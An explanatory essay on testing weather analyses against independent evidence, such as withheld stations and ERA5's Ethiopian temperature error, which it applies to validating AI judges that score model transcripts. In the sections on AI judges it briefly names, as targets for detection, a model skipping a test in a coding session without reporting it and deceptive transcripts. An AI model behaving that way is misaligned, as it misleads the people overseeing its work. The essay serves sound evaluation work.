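Measurements that helped produce an analysis are a poor test of it, so meteorologists keep some out of the assimilation and use them only for checking. This isn't always enough, because a measurement that wasn't assimilated can still affect the analysis or share its errors.

### How evidence loses its independence

In the earlier thermometer example, the background forecast has an error variance of 1, the thermometer has 4 and the analysis has 0.8. To check the figure of 0.8, a tester could average the squared difference between the analysis and a thermometer over many cases, then subtract the thermometer's error variance. The result depends on which thermometer the tester chooses:

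| Thermometer used for the check | Mean squared difference | After subtracting 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The one that the centre assimilated | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| A withheld one with partly the same errors | 4.0 | 0 |
| A withheld one with independent errors | 4.8 | 0.8 |

The analysis contains a fifth of the assimilated thermometer's error, so the mean squared difference between the analysis and the thermometer used to check it is 0.8 + 4 − 0.4 × the covariance between the two thermometers' errors. Subtracting the checking thermometer's error variance of 4 gives an estimate of the analysis's error variance. If the assimilated thermometer is also used for the check, the covariance is 4 and the estimate is −0.8, which is impossible for a variance. The centre never assimilated readings from the withheld thermometer in the middle row, but that thermometer might be the same make as the assimilated one and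 read too warm in the same strong sunlight. If the covariance between their errors is 2, the estimate is zero and the analysis looks perfect.

Tuning can have a similar effect. Suppose a centre leaves a thermometer out of the assimilation but adjusts its model until it matches the thermometer on average. If the thermometer reads 0.5 °C too warm, the analysis will also be 0.5 °C too warm, and a check against that thermometer will show no bias.

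Evidence can also lose its independence when a centre decides which data to accept. If the centre rejects neighbouring stations because they disagree with a withheld one, the analysis will fit the withheld station too well. The model can also influence which stations are left for testing. ECMWF's *Interpretation of data selection information* explains that a large difference between a station and the model may come from an error in either, and that ECMWF may exclude the station while it investigates. A tester who also drops such stations would hide the model's failures, as with the quality checks described earlier. Testing only on the excluded stations would make the model look worse than it is, because ECMWF also excludes stations on coasts and in mountains where its grid is too coarse to represent local conditions.

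### Withheld stations, new instruments and field campaigns

A centre can withhold stations from its analysis in rotation, a method called cross-validation. Ménard and Deshaies-Jacques, in *Evaluation of Analysis by Cross-Validation. Part I*, used it to test Canada's analyses of air pollution over North America. They divided about 1,300 ozone stations into three sets, made an analysis from two and checked it against the third, then repeated this until each set had been used for checking.

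Over 60 days in the summer of 2014, the difference between measured and analysed ozone had a variance of 51.02 parts per billion squared at the withheld stations, but only 22.77 at the stations used in the same analyses. The correlations at withheld and used stations were 0.74 and 0.85 for ozone, and 0.54 and 0.74 for fine particles, respectively. Checking only the used stations would have made the analyses seem much better than they were between stations.

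The withheld stations also showed how much weight to give the observations. More weight always improved the fit at the used stations, even when the analysis was copying those stations' errors, but at the withheld stations the fit improved only up to a point and then got worse. Tuning on the used stations would therefore give observations too much weight, whereas in Bowler and colleagues' experiment, tuning a system against its own analyses gave them too little.

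Ménard and Deshaies-Jacques used the same withheld stations to choose the best weight and to report the scores. That is a form of tuning, but choosing a single setting with so many stations probably didn't raise the scores much. Their quality control is a bigger concern. Before dividing the stations, they discarded any ozone reading more than 50 parts per billion from the model's value, so the test couldn't reveal the model's largest errors. They also assumed that errors at different stations were unrelated.

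New instruments are another source of unused evidence. ECMWF monitors new stations and satellites passively for a while, comparing their readings with the model without assimilating them. For example, ECMWF's log for November 2025 lists passive monitoring of radio occultation data from the new Metop-SG A1 satellite. These comparisons test the analysis as well as the instrument, but only until ECMWF starts assimilating the data.

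Field campaigns can provide measurements from places with few regular observations. *Improved Performance of ERA5 in Arctic Gateway* (Graham, Hudson and Maturilli, 2019) used data from weather balloons launched from two ships between Greenland and Svalbard in August and September 2017. One ship sent the data from its 23 balloons to the network that supplies weather centres. The other launched 27 balloons but didn't transmit the data, so no reanalysis could assimilate it.

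ERA5's typical temperature error was 0.6 °C for the transmitted soundings and 1.0 °C for the untransmitted ones. For wind speed, the errors were 1.3 and 1.9 metres per second. Assimilation probably explains part of the gap, but the ships were about 330 km apart on average, and the one that didn't transmit was in colder water near Greenland, where reanalyses are less accurate for temperature. The other four reanalyses had much smaller gaps for wind speed, and the US reanalysis MERRA-2 had the same wind error for both ships, but two of the four had temperature gaps at least as large as ERA5's. Both ships used the same type of radiosonde, the instrument package that a balloon carries. If that type has a systematic error, even the untransmitted soundings aren't fully independent of the analysis.

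Independent measurements are especially useful when several reanalyses share an error. *Assessment of Atmospheric Reanalyses With Independent Observations in the Weddell Sea* found that four reanalyses were 2.0 to 2.8 °C too warm near the surface off Antarctica. Comparing the reanalyses' average temperatures with each other would have shown differences of at most 0.8 °C.

### Testing the Twentieth Century Reanalysis from above

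The Twentieth Century Reanalysis deliberately assimilates only surface air pressure, so that its record can be consistent and go back long before satellites and regular balloon launches. It also takes sea temperatures and sea ice from other datasets. A forecast model works out the rest of the atmosphere, including winds and temperatures many kilometres up. Measurements from kites, aircraft and balloons can therefore test the reanalysis without having to be withheld from it.

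Compo (2011) compared the second version, which had no measurements from above the ground, with upper-air measurements from Lindenberg in Germany, where records go back to 1905. For the 500 hPa height, the correlation was 0.90 for 1905–1938 and above 0.96 for later radiosondes. The later figure is similar to the skill of a modern three-day forecast.

The third version covers 1806 to 2015. Slivinski, Compo and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of the Performance of the Twentieth Century Reanalysis Version 3*, compared it with soundings from eleven more stations, mostly from the 1940s or 1950s onwards. Their results for the 500 hPa height include these four:

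| Station | Soundings | Typical difference from the reanalysis | Typical variation in the soundings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 51,888 | 25 m | 128 m | 0.98 |
| Sydney | 10,680 | 31 m | 78 m | 0.92 |
| Darwin | 31,597 | 16 m | 21 m | 0.69 |
| Niamey | 29,582 | 18 m | 21 m | 0.53 |

The reanalysis has a much lower correlation at Niamey, in the tropics, than at Moscow, even though its typical difference in metres is smaller. The height varies so little at Niamey that a small error hides most of the variation. Some of that error may come from the soundings. Slivinski and colleagues assume a typical observation error of 15–25 m at this level, which could account for the whole difference of 18 m. We therefore can't tell from the soundings whether the reanalysis is good or bad at Niamey.

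The soundings also tested the reanalysis's uncertainty estimate, which comes from the spread of an 80-member ensemble. At Lindenberg, the spread was about right for 1952–1980 but often too large for 1981–2001. In the previous version, the spread was nearly always too small.

However, Slivinski and colleagues removed the average seasonal cycle from the reanalysis and the soundings separately, which also removed any constant difference between them. The correlation of 0.98 with independent soundings therefore doesn't rule out a constant bias. When the researchers compared long-term averages, the Twentieth Century Reanalysis was about 1–1.5 °C warmer than both ERA5 and a Japanese reanalysis through much of the middle and upper troposphere, roughly four to nine kilometres up, and had larger biases above that.

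Soundings can also help when two reanalyses disagree. For 1958–1978, Compo found a correlation below 0.5 between the Twentieth Century Reanalysis and ERA-40, an earlier ECMWF reanalysis, at an altitude of about nine kilometres around the Antarctic Peninsula. The Twentieth Century Reanalysis had a correlation above 0.85 with the soundings from a station there, which suggests that ERA-40 was responsible for much of the disagreement, even though it had used many more kinds of observations. Near the equator, the Twentieth Century Reanalysis matched the soundings less well than it matched ERA-40.

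Independent evidence can be wrong too. In 1971 and 1972, the Lindenberg temperatures disagreed with the reanalysis unusually often. Lindenberg had changed its instruments in 1971, and soundings from nearby Berlin still agreed with the reanalysis, so Compo suspected the new instruments. In a later talk, Compo used the reanalysis to examine suspicious soundings from a ship's voyage in 1938–39 and tried shifting their recorded altitudes by 1,500 m. That may rescue valuable data, but a sounding corrected to fit the reanalysis is no longer an independent test of it.

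### What withholding data costs the forecast

A weather service can't simply copy the Twentieth Century Reanalysis, because its users need the best forecast it can make. Suppose a second thermometer in the example is as good as the first, with independent errors. Assimilating both would reduce the analysis error variance from 0.8 to about 0.67. If the service keeps the second thermometer for testing, it learns more about the analysis, but the error variance stays at 0.8.

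A working group at an ECMWF workshop discussed this dilemma (*Working Group Reports*, 2009). It wanted centres to verify forecasts against independent observations more often, but asked how much withholding data would harm the system and "how independent anyway" the withheld data would be. It recommended using satellite data that centres already discard. Satellites take many measurements close together, and centres assimilate only some of them, which is called thinning. The group proposed comparing the unused measurements with forecasts, using a more detailed radiation model than the one used in assimilation.

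This wouldn't make the forecast worse, and the more detailed model could avoid some errors in the usual observation operator. But the unused measurements come from the same instruments as the assimilated ones. According to the same report, errors in the data from two infrared sounders, IASI and AIRS, are correlated in ways that ECMWF didn't know exactly. The unused measurements could therefore share some errors with the assimilated ones, as the withheld thermometer might, and make the analysis look too good.

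The Canadian air quality team withholds stations only in occasional experiments, so its operational analysis can use every station. Its routine checks use the same stations as the analysis, and it runs a fuller test when it changes the system. However, the experiments test a slightly worse analysis made from two-thirds of the stations.

### Later years and AI weather models

For an AI weather model, the training data also need to stay separate from the test. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) describes a plan to compare AI and physical models without overlapping training and test data, drawn up after a workshop of more than 200 experts. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization.)

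*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting comparison, which uses only forecasts from 2024 because many AI models were trained on data up to 2022 and then fine-tuned on somewhat later data. The forecasts start three days apart, giving 122 that are largely independent of one another. A longer period would have included more extreme weather, but also years that some models had trained on. The organisers also asked for optional daily forecasts to get more cases of tropical cyclones.

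Separate years don't remove the problem of own-analysis verification, so McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues also provide analyses from five centres.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models that simulate the climate over decades. The models are trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and tested against ERA5 data from 2015 to 2024. As with Pangu-Weather, the training and test data cover different years but share ERA5's persistent errors.

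Henn and colleagues also forbid carbon dioxide levels as a model input. Carbon dioxide rises steadily, so a model could infer the date from it and learn when particular events happened, such as a strong El Niño. This would improve its results for the training years without making it a better model of the climate. Language model tests have a similar problem when a date or file name in a test item reveals the item's source.

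### Holdouts for AI judges

An AI judge needs its own holdout, a set of trusted labels that nobody used to build it. The weather cases suggest several ways in which a label can fail this test:

- The judge's developers included the labelled item in its training data or as an example in its prompt.
- They used the label to choose the judge's model, wording or score threshold.
- They kept the label because the judge agreed with it.
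- The person who wrote the label saw the judge's verdict first, or relied on the same misleading transcript.

Tuning a prompt can quickly raise its score without making it better. Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of a judge's prompt, each of which would agree with people 85% of the time over many cases. On 100 labelled items, chance typically moves each version's score by 3.6 points. If these chance differences are independent between versions, the highest score will average about 92%, although no version is really better than 85%. Similar prompts tend to make the same mistakes, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but the developer would need fresh labels to measure it.

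Rotation is less useful here than in weather forecasting. An assimilation program can make a new analysis unaffected by the withheld stations, but a person who has read 100 difficult transcripts can't forget them while rewriting a prompt. The developer should set aside the final holdout before anyone starts writing the prompt. If the judge fails on it and the developer uses those failures to improve the prompt, the next version needs new labels.

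The test items also have to be new to the model that the judge scores. If the model has trained on them, it may have learned to behave well on just those items, and even correct grades could be misleading about how it behaves elsewhere. If the judge has seen the items with their labels, its agreement with people will look too high, even if the scored model has never seen them. Both models may have trained on a public benchmark, so privately written items are safer.

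The holdout should include the kinds of cases testers need the judge to score. The Twentieth Century Reanalysis would have looked excellent if it had been tested only in Moscow. Similarly, high agreement on obvious refusals and polite answers is weak evidence that the judge can score a long coding session in which a model skips a test without reporting it. Labels on older models' transcripts also become less relevant when a new model behaves differently.

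Anthropic published a small validation of this kind in December 2025 for Bloom, an open-source tool that generates and scores tests of a chosen behaviour. The researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models, using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores order the transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Opus 4.1 agreed with people particularly well on the highest and lowest scores, which helps when testers use a threshold to decide whether a behaviour occurred.

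That is encouraging, but with only 40 transcripts, a standard approximation puts the uncertainty in a correlation of 0.86 at about 0.72 to 0.93. Choosing the best of 11 judges on the same transcripts also makes the winner's figure somewhat too high, as with the 20 prompts. A judge that scored every transcript two points too low would still have a perfect rank correlation, so this measure can miss a constant bias, as the sounding comparison did.

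### How many labels are enough?

Suppose a judge matches human labels on 360 of 400 held-out items, or 90%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, so the judge's true agreement rate on such items is probably between about 87% and 93%, the usual 95% range. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many labels. Some of the disagreements may be mistakes in the human labels.

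The calculation also assumes that the 400 items are independent. If they are ten variations on each of 40 scenarios, and the judge is always right or always wrong on a whole scenario, there are only 40 independent cases, and the uncertainty would be about 9 points either way. The three-day gaps between the forecasts in *WP-MIP* serve to avoid this kind of repetition.

For rare behaviour, even a perfect result leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose people read 400 randomly chosen conversations and find no violations. If the true rate were 0.75%, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result (0.9925^400 ≈ 0.05), so a rate of up to about 0.75% remains plausible. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit. At that rate, a model would commit about 7,500 violations in a million conversations. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 conversations without a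 violation.

If an AI judge reads the conversations instead, the limit also depends on how many violations it misses. A judge that catches only half of them could report none in 400 conversations even if the true rate were as high as 1.5%.

As in the earlier deception filter example, overall agreement is a poor measure of how many violations the judge misses. If 1% of conversations contain a violation, a random sample of 400 would include about four. Even if the judge caught all four, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 47%.

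Testers can find more violations by sampling the conversations that the judge flags, but they also need to check some that it passes. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 100,000 conversations. People check 200 of the flagged ones and find 150 real violations, which suggests about 750 in all 1,000. They then check 400 of the 99,000 unflagged conversations and find none. Up to 0.75% of the unflagged conversations, or about 740, could still contain violations, so the judge might have caught anywhere from about half of the violations to all of them. Checking 4,000 unflagged conversations and finding none would raise the low end of that range to about 91%.

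Testers can also write violations themselves and see whether the judge catches them. They can write as many cases as they have time for, and this takes much less work than reading thousands of harmless conversations. But the result applies only to violations like the ones they wrote, and the judge may miss kinds of deception they didn't think of.

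## Finding the errors in the reference itself

A holdout can show how often a reference is wrong, but it may not reveal where the errors are or what causes them. In January 2026, Christensen and colleagues described an error in ERA5 that recurs over several decades. They found it by accident while studying GraphCast's mistakes.

### A GraphCast error that was really in ERA5

Christensen and colleagues tested whether GraphCast behaves in a physically sensible way over very short periods. They started a forecast from ERA5 every six hours from 2014 to 2016, ran it for one six-hour step and compared its temperature two metres above the ground with ERA5's. They deliberately chose years from GraphCast's training period to see how well the model imitated the ERA5 data it had learned from.

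A statistical search for recurring error patterns pointed to the Ethiopian Highlands at 06 UTC. On 23 and 25 January 2016, for example, GraphCast was up to 5 K colder than ERA5 in an area about 1,000 km across, centred near Addis Ababa. This cold patch was missing on the other four days that the team mapped that week.

Since ERA5 was the reference, it looked as if GraphCast had missed some warm mornings. ERA5's own maps didn't look suspicious. Ethiopia was warmer than usual on those days, but Saudi Arabia and Mozambique also had warm spells that week, and GraphCast showed no such error there. The researchers took several steps to find out which of the two was wrong:

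- They plotted the average temperature over part of Ethiopia from day to day. ERA5 jumped on the suspicious mornings, but GraphCast didn't.
- They looked at ECMWF's operational system. Its analysis jumped too, while its background forecasts behaved like GraphCast's.
- They compared ERA5's cloud, rain, evaporation, radiation and humidity on days with and without a jump, and found no significant difference.
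- They checked ERA5's temperatures at the ground surface and higher in the air. Neither jumped.

The second step is weak evidence by itself, because both forecasting models could have missed a short-lived weather event. The last two steps are more convincing, because real weather could hardly warm the air at two metres by several degrees over such a large area without affecting the ground below or the air above. The researchers concluded that the error was in ERA5.

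A case counted as faulty if GraphCast was more than 1.5 K colder than ERA5 on average over a box six degrees of latitude by six of longitude. In 2014–2016, 7.2% of cases at 06 UTC were faulty, compared with 1.5% at 00 UTC and almost none at 12 and 18 UTC. The 06 UTC rate was 8.0% in 1980, 3.6% in 1990, 0.5% in 2000 and 2.7% in 2010, so the 7.2% rate doesn't apply to the whole record.

### How a noon reading became a morning one

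ECMWF estimates ERA5's two-metre temperature in a separate step called optimal interpolation, rather than taking it directly from 4D-Var. This step combines station reports with a background forecast for 00, 06, 12 or 18 UTC. If a station has no report for that hour, the system uses the station's report nearest in time, within three hours. If two are equally near, it uses the later one.

A cluster of Ethiopian stations often skips 06 UTC, which is 9 a.m. there, and reports at 09 UTC, which is noon. The system then compares a noon temperature with a forecast for 9 a.m. A reading from 03 UTC is often available too, but the system always chooses the later one, so the temperature it uses is always too warm.

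A quality check usually rejects the noon readings because they are more than 7.5 °C warmer than the forecast. But on days when the temperature rises less between morning and noon, the difference can fall just below this limit, and the system accepts a reading that may be 7 °C too warm for the hour.

The weighting formula shows how this could shift the analysis by about 5 K. The system assumes a typical error of 1.5 K for the background and 2 K for a station, so one station gets a weight of 2.25 / (2.25 + 4) = 0.36. A reading 7 K above the forecast would raise the analysis there by 2.5 K. If four neighbouring stations all give such readings and the system treats their errors as independent, their average has an assumed error variance of 1 K². Its weight is 0.69, and the analysis rises by 4.8 K. But the four errors aren't independent, because all four readings come from the wrong time.

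The shortage of stations spreads the error further. ECMWF uses the 50 nearest stations for each grid point, but this part of Ethiopia, about 700 km across, typically has only 20–30 reports at a time, so a few bad readings can affect a large area. The researchers thought the shortage fully explained the error until the team members at ECMWF discovered the problem with reporting times. Outsiders can notice an error like this, but they may need help from the people who run the system to explain it.

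Christensen and colleagues recommend comparing each report with a forecast for the time of the reading, and using earlier reports as well as later ones. Letting 4D-Var produce the two-metre temperatures would be more thorough, since it already accounts for when each observation was made.

Patterns in GraphCast's errors can also point to a fault in GraphCast. *Role of the ocean for fast atmospheric evolution revealed by machine learning* (2026) links some of these errors to the ocean, which GraphCast receives no information about. They change with the seasons and are largest where earlier research found that the ocean strongly affects the atmosphere. The Ethiopian errors instead depended on when the stations sent their reports.

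### An uncertainty estimate that was too small

ERA5 comes with an uncertainty estimate based on the spread of a ten-member ensemble. Christensen and colleagues checked whether the spread reflected the Ethiopian error. They didn't know the true temperature, so they used GraphCast's forecast instead, which is reasonable when ERA5's error is much larger than the forecast's.

At Addis Ababa, larger errors were more common on days with a larger spread, so the spread was somewhat useful as an estimate of error. But it was only about half as large as the error. In the 10% of cases with the largest errors, the typical error was 3.0 K and the spread was 0.51 K, barely more than the 0.45 K in other cases. The ensemble mainly represents random errors, and every member can receive the same noon readings.

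The researchers still recommend using the spread to give less weight to doubtful analyses when training and scoring AI models. They note that WeatherBench left it out.

GraphCast may have learned a small bias from the faulty mornings. On normal mornings, its 06 UTC forecasts for the Ethiopian box were 0.14 K too warm on average. A model that can't predict which mornings will be faulty can minimise its squared error by making every forecast slightly too warm. The fault affected about 4.4% of mornings on average across the five periods sampled. With a 3 K error that often, the bias that minimises squared error would be 0.13 K, though the close match could be a coincidence. Only about 1% of roughly 186,000 randomly placed land boxes had a stronger warm bias, but cold biases of the same size were fairly common.

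Faulty starting data had little effect on GraphCast. Forecasts that started from a faulty analysis had an average bias of −0.15 K six hours later, compared with −0.045 K for other forecasts.

### Four other sources of error in reanalyses

In the Arctic, the main problem is the physics of the forecast model. Snow insulates sea ice, so the snow's surface can become much colder than the ice underneath. *On the warm bias in atmospheric reanalyses induced by the missing snow* (Batrak and Müller, 2019) found that reanalyses and weather forecasts overestimated the surface temperature of sea ice by 5–10 °C, mainly because their models had no snow layer on the ice.

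The size and direction of the error also depend on the weather. *Surface temperature comparison of the Arctic winter MOSAiC observations, ERA5 reanalysis* compared ERA5 with measurements from an expedition that drifted with the sea ice. ERA5's surface temperature was 4 °C too warm on average under clear skies, but too cold under thick cloud. A forecast with the correct clear-sky temperature would therefore look 4 °C too cold on average when scored against ERA5. ERA5's warm and cold errors would partly cancel in an average over the whole winter, so researchers need to map errors by weather conditions as well as by place and time.

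Observations hardly constrain rainfall in ERA5. Lavers, Hersbach and colleagues (2023), in *An improved estimate of daily precipitation from the ERA5 reanalysis*, explain that ERA5's standard rainfall data come from short forecasts. The only rain gauge measurements ERA5 uses are those combined with radar data for the eastern United States since 2009. Other observations improve the humidity and winds at the start of each forecast, but the model still predicts the rainfall itself.

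The errors also vary by place and season. *An evaluation of ERA5 precipitation for climate monitoring* compared ERA5 with 5,637 rain gauge stations from 2001 to 2020. Random errors were largest in the tropics and smallest in winter outside the tropics.

Lavers and colleagues used the same stations to test rainfall taken from inside the 4D-Var window, where observations constrain the model more closely. This reduced the RMSE at 87.5% of stations, though only by 2.6% on average. At 73.6% of stations, it also worsened the model's error of producing light rain on dry days. Rasp and colleagues still use ERA5 as the rainfall reference for every model in WeatherBench 2, but advise caution about the results.

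Assimilation settings can cause errors too. ERA5 is too cold in the lower stratosphere, about 20 km up, from 2000 to 2006. *Global stratospheric temperature bias and other stratospheric aspects of ERA5 and ERA5.1* (Simmons, Soci and colleagues, 2020) traces this to the assumed covariances of background errors, which determine how far an observation's influence extends. ECMWF had estimated them from a recent period with plenty of radio occultation data. Before 2006, such data were scarce, and the settings kept weather balloon data from correcting the model's cold bias over a large enough area. At one tropical location about 30 km up, the assumed correlation faded over 260 km, compared with 425 km in a version based on 1979.

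The cold model then distorted the satellite data. ECMWF uses other evidence as a standard to estimate and remove each satellite instrument's bias. The balloons' influence was so limited that the model itself became the standard. Because the model was too cold, the system overestimated the satellites' warm bias and lowered their readings too far.

ERA-Interim, the reanalysis before ERA5, had a similar problem after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. Its model didn't include the volcanic particles that warmed the stratosphere, so the system treated some of the real warming as a change in the satellites' bias.

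ECMWF reran 2000–2006 with the settings based on 1979 and released the result as ERA5.1. In the lower stratosphere, it matches weather balloons about as well as ERA-Interim does. But Simmons and colleagues say it fixes only one of several problems in the upper stratosphere, and that forecasts started from it were slightly worse than those started from ERA5 for a time around 2005.

Changes in the observing system can create false trends even when the assimilation system stays the same. In August 1998, ERA-Interim switched to a different satellite instrument as its standard for the upper stratosphere, and its global average temperature nearly 50 km up jumped by about 5 K. A jump of that size near the middle of an otherwise flat 40-year record would give a fitted warming trend of about 1.9 K per decade. Simmons and colleagues report that, after adjustment for such jumps, ERA-Interim cools by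 more than 1 K per decade near that height. The jump was therefore large enough to make real cooling look like warming.

ERA5 used both kinds of instrument for several years, which made the change more gradual but didn't remove it. But a change over time may be real. *AtmoRep* (Lessig, Luise and colleagues, 2023) found that ERA5's distribution of near-surface vorticity (the local rotation of the air) differs between 1979–1984 and 2017–2022, and that its AI model had partly learned this difference. The difference could come from the climate, the observations or both, and a model trained on ERA5 could learn it whatever the cause.

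### What ERA6 changes

ECMWF began producing ERA6, the successor to ERA5, in 2026. In August, Hersbach and colleagues reported that the ten-year sections starting in 2007 and 2017 were being produced, and that those starting in 1987 and 1997 would follow in the coming months. Each section takes slightly more than a year to produce. The full record will go back to at least 1950.

ERA6 has a 14 km grid and adds snow on top of sea ice, which should help with the Arctic bias. It also corrects for the model's temperature bias in the stratosphere, which Hersbach, Bell and colleagues expect to improve climate trends there (*From ERA5 to ERA6*, 2026). But ERA6 still uses optimal interpolation for some surface quantities, and Hersbach and colleagues don't mention the Ethiopian error. Until ERA6 data are available, it would be unwise to assume that ECMWF has fixed it.

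A better reference can change a forecast's score considerably. When Storm Egon crossed the English Channel in January 2017, the strongest measured gust was 40.6 metres per second. The maximum gust was 32.7 in the ERA5 reanalysis and 38.7 in an early ERA6 run. A forecast of 38 would seem 5.3 too strong against ERA5 but 0.7 too weak against the ERA6 run. To compare that forecast with a newer one, a researcher would have to score both against the same reanalysis.

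### Auditing an AI judge by slice

The weather studies don't deal with AI judges, but testers could look for errors in a judge's verdicts in much the same way. An overall score can hide a local problem. In 2014–2016, the 06 UTC error in the Ethiopian box affected only about 0.0015% of ERA5's two-metre temperature data at the four main hours, weighted by area, so no global average would have revealed it.

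Testers can check an AI judge separately on different kinds of transcripts, or slices. Suppose people and a judge each count the rule violations in 1,000 transcripts:

| | Transcripts | Violations found by people | Violations found by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long coding sessions | 500 | 50 | 20 |
| Fictional role-play | 500 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 60 |

The judge's total number of violations is correct, but only because its errors cancel. It misses most violations in coding and overcounts them in role-play. ERA5's errors under clear and cloudy skies in the Arctic can partly cancel in the same way.

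Suppose a new model commits half as many violations in coding and the same number in role-play. The true total falls from 60 to 35. If the judge still catches 40% of the coding violations and otherwise scores as before, its total falls only from 60 to 50, so most of the improvement doesn't show up in the score.

It isn't always obvious how to group transcripts for an audit. Grouping them by subject might miss an error that depends on a transcript's length, language or format. For example, a program might cut the end off long transcripts before passing them to the judge. It might also attach a test result to the wrong step, much like using a noon weather reading for 9 a.m.

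Searching many slices also produces false alarms. If a tester checks 100 slices that have no real problem, about five will look unusual at the common 5% threshold. A suspicious slice therefore needs a second check on new transcripts. Christensen and colleagues similarly looked for the Ethiopian error in other years.

### Using a strong model to find wrong labels

GraphCast learned from ERA5, but its forecasts could still expose some of ERA5's errors. A strong AI model can similarly expose mistakes in labels, whether people or another model wrote them.

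Suppose 300 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and each label can only be "honest" or "deceptive". A model that is right 95% of the time labels the same transcripts, and its errors are independent of the existing ones. It will disagree with about 285 of the wrong labels and 485 of the correct ones. People who carefully read the 770 transcripts where the labels disagree could find about 285 of the 300 mistakes. A random sample of 770 transcripts would contain only about 23 mistakes.

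The readers shouldn't assume either answer is correct, and ideally they shouldn't know which one came from the model. They should look for evidence that neither the labeller nor the model used, such as an action log. Christensen and colleagues checked the ground and the air above in a similar way, although those values also came from ERA5.

Finding the cause of a mistake is also useful. If the original labellers saw only the last 20 messages of each conversation, the tester should recheck every longer conversation, including those where the strong model agreed with the label. Correcting only the disagreements would leave errors that the model and labellers share.

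Auditing only the disagreements can even make a score less accurate if the model and the labels share errors. Suppose the strong model makes the same mistake on 150 of the 300 wrong labels, and makes another 350 mistakes where the labels are right. It is 95% accurate and agrees with 95% of the labels. Checking every disagreement would correct the other 150 wrong labels, which halves the label error rate from 3% to 1.5%. The model would then agree with 96.5% of the labels, but its accuracy would still be 95%.

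In *GraphCast faithfully reproduces ERA5 near-surface wind speed at Antarctic stations*, Guk reports that GraphCast's winds agree closely with ERA5's, but ERA5's differ substantially from the measurements. That difference would be hard to find by looking for disagreements between GraphCast and ERA5.

Testers should therefore also check a random sample of cases where the model and labels agree. In the example, 150 of the 9,500 agreements are wrong, so a sample of 400 would contain about six errors. A sample of that size is enough to show that the problem exists, but not to find every error.

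Testers can also publish information about each label's certainty, such as how many people agreed on it and what evidence they saw. This has the same limitation as ERA5's ensemble spread. If three people read the same incomplete transcript, they may all agree on the wrong answer.

### Rescoring old results with a new judge

Replacing an AI judge can create a false trend, much as changing satellites did in ERA-Interim. Suppose a laboratory reports that violations fell from 8% of conversations with its old model to 5% with its new one, but it also changed the judge between the two tests. The laboratory then uses the new judge to score the old model's saved transcripts:

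| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8% | 5.5% |
| New model | Not scored | 5% |

With the same judge, the rate falls from 5.5% to 5%, so the model improved by half a percentage point. The other 2.5 points of the apparent improvement came from changing the judge.

Even the half-point difference could be due to chance. With 1,000 independent conversations per model, the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point. Half a point would equal two standard errors at around 16,000 conversations per model, though testing both models on the same scenarios could reduce that number.

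If the old judge is still available, the laboratory should also use it to score the new model. A result of 7.5% would mean that both judges measured the same half-point improvement, but at 8.5% their results would conflict on whether the model had improved.

Rescoring makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show which judge is more accurate. People can find out by reading the transcripts on which the judges disagree. Suppose the old judge flagged 80 of the old model's 1,000 transcripts and the new one flagged 55, with 50 in common. That leaves 35 to read, 30 flagged only by the old judge and 5 only by the new one. If most of the 30 were false alarms, the new judge is probably better, but if most were real violations, its rate is lower because it missed them. Violations that both judges missed would still need a separate check.

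To keep a judge fixed, a laboratory has to save the judge's prompt, rubric, score threshold and transcript format as well as the model version. ERA5's stratospheric temperatures jumped in 2000 because ECMWF joined two production runs with different covariance settings, even though both used the same forecasting model.

A laboratory may lose access to an old judge if another company runs it, so it could prepare by using the old and new judges side by side for a while. Simmons and colleagues recommend a similar overlap for continuing ERA-Interim's upper-stratosphere record with ERA5, using about ten years of shared data to adjust for the average difference. A fixed adjustment would be riskier for judges, because the difference between their scores may depend on what kinds of violations a new model commits.

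If the laboratory has also changed the auditor model that runs the test conversations, it would need to test the old model again with the new auditor, not just rescore the old transcripts.

A fixed judge can still produce a false trend if the transcripts change. Suppose it catches 80% of violations in short transcripts and 50% in long ones, with no false alarms, and the true violation rate stays at 6% for both. If the share of long transcripts rises from 20% to 80%, the reported rate falls from 4.4% to 3.4%, although the models behave no better. Reporting short and long transcripts separately would show that neither rate had changed.

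## Correcting a score with a small set of trusted labels

An audit may show that an AI judge flags too many or too few transcripts. Testers can still use its scores if they can estimate the average error and subtract it. Weather centres correct satellite measurements this way every day, but first they have to decide whether the satellite or the forecast model is wrong.

### Is the model or the instrument biased?

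If a satellite instrument reads 1 °C warmer than the background forecast day after day, the instrument may have a warm bias, the model may have a cold bias, or both. Dee explains in *Detection and Correction of Model Bias During Data Assimilation* that no general method can separate the two biases without a true reference, so a forecasting centre has to add assumptions. Attributing the difference to the model is reasonable if several independent kinds of instrument show the same large-scale difference and a known weakness in the model would explain it.

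Dee and Todling (1999), in *Data Assimilation in the Presence of Forecast Bias*, attributed systematic differences between NASA's humidity forecasts and weather balloon measurements to the model. They assumed that the balloons' average error was small, though they acknowledged that humidity sensors can have biases that nobody could correct in real time. Ordinary assimilation only halved the apparent bias, because the analysis keeps part of the forecast's error. They then used the balloon measurements to estimate the forecast bias and subtracted it before each assimilation, which removed almost all of the apparent bias in regions with balloons. Elsewhere the estimated bias stayed at zero, so the forecasts were not corrected.

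With satellites, centres usually make the opposite assumption and correct the instrument. Most use variational bias correction, which estimates the instrument's bias and the state of the atmosphere together. For each satellite channel, the bias is a simple formula such as

bias = β₀ + β₁ × thickness of an air layer + β₂ × viewing angle

The assimilation system adjusts the β values in every cycle to make the corrected measurements fit the forecast and the other observations. The Met Office introduced the method in its global model in 2016. Eyre (2017), in *The effect of NWP model bias on radiance bias correction schemes*, reports that errors in 24-hour forecasts of 500 hPa height fell by 7.1% in the northern hemisphere and 5.9% in the southern. Those errors were measured against the analysis, so errors shared by the forecast and the analysis may have affected the result.

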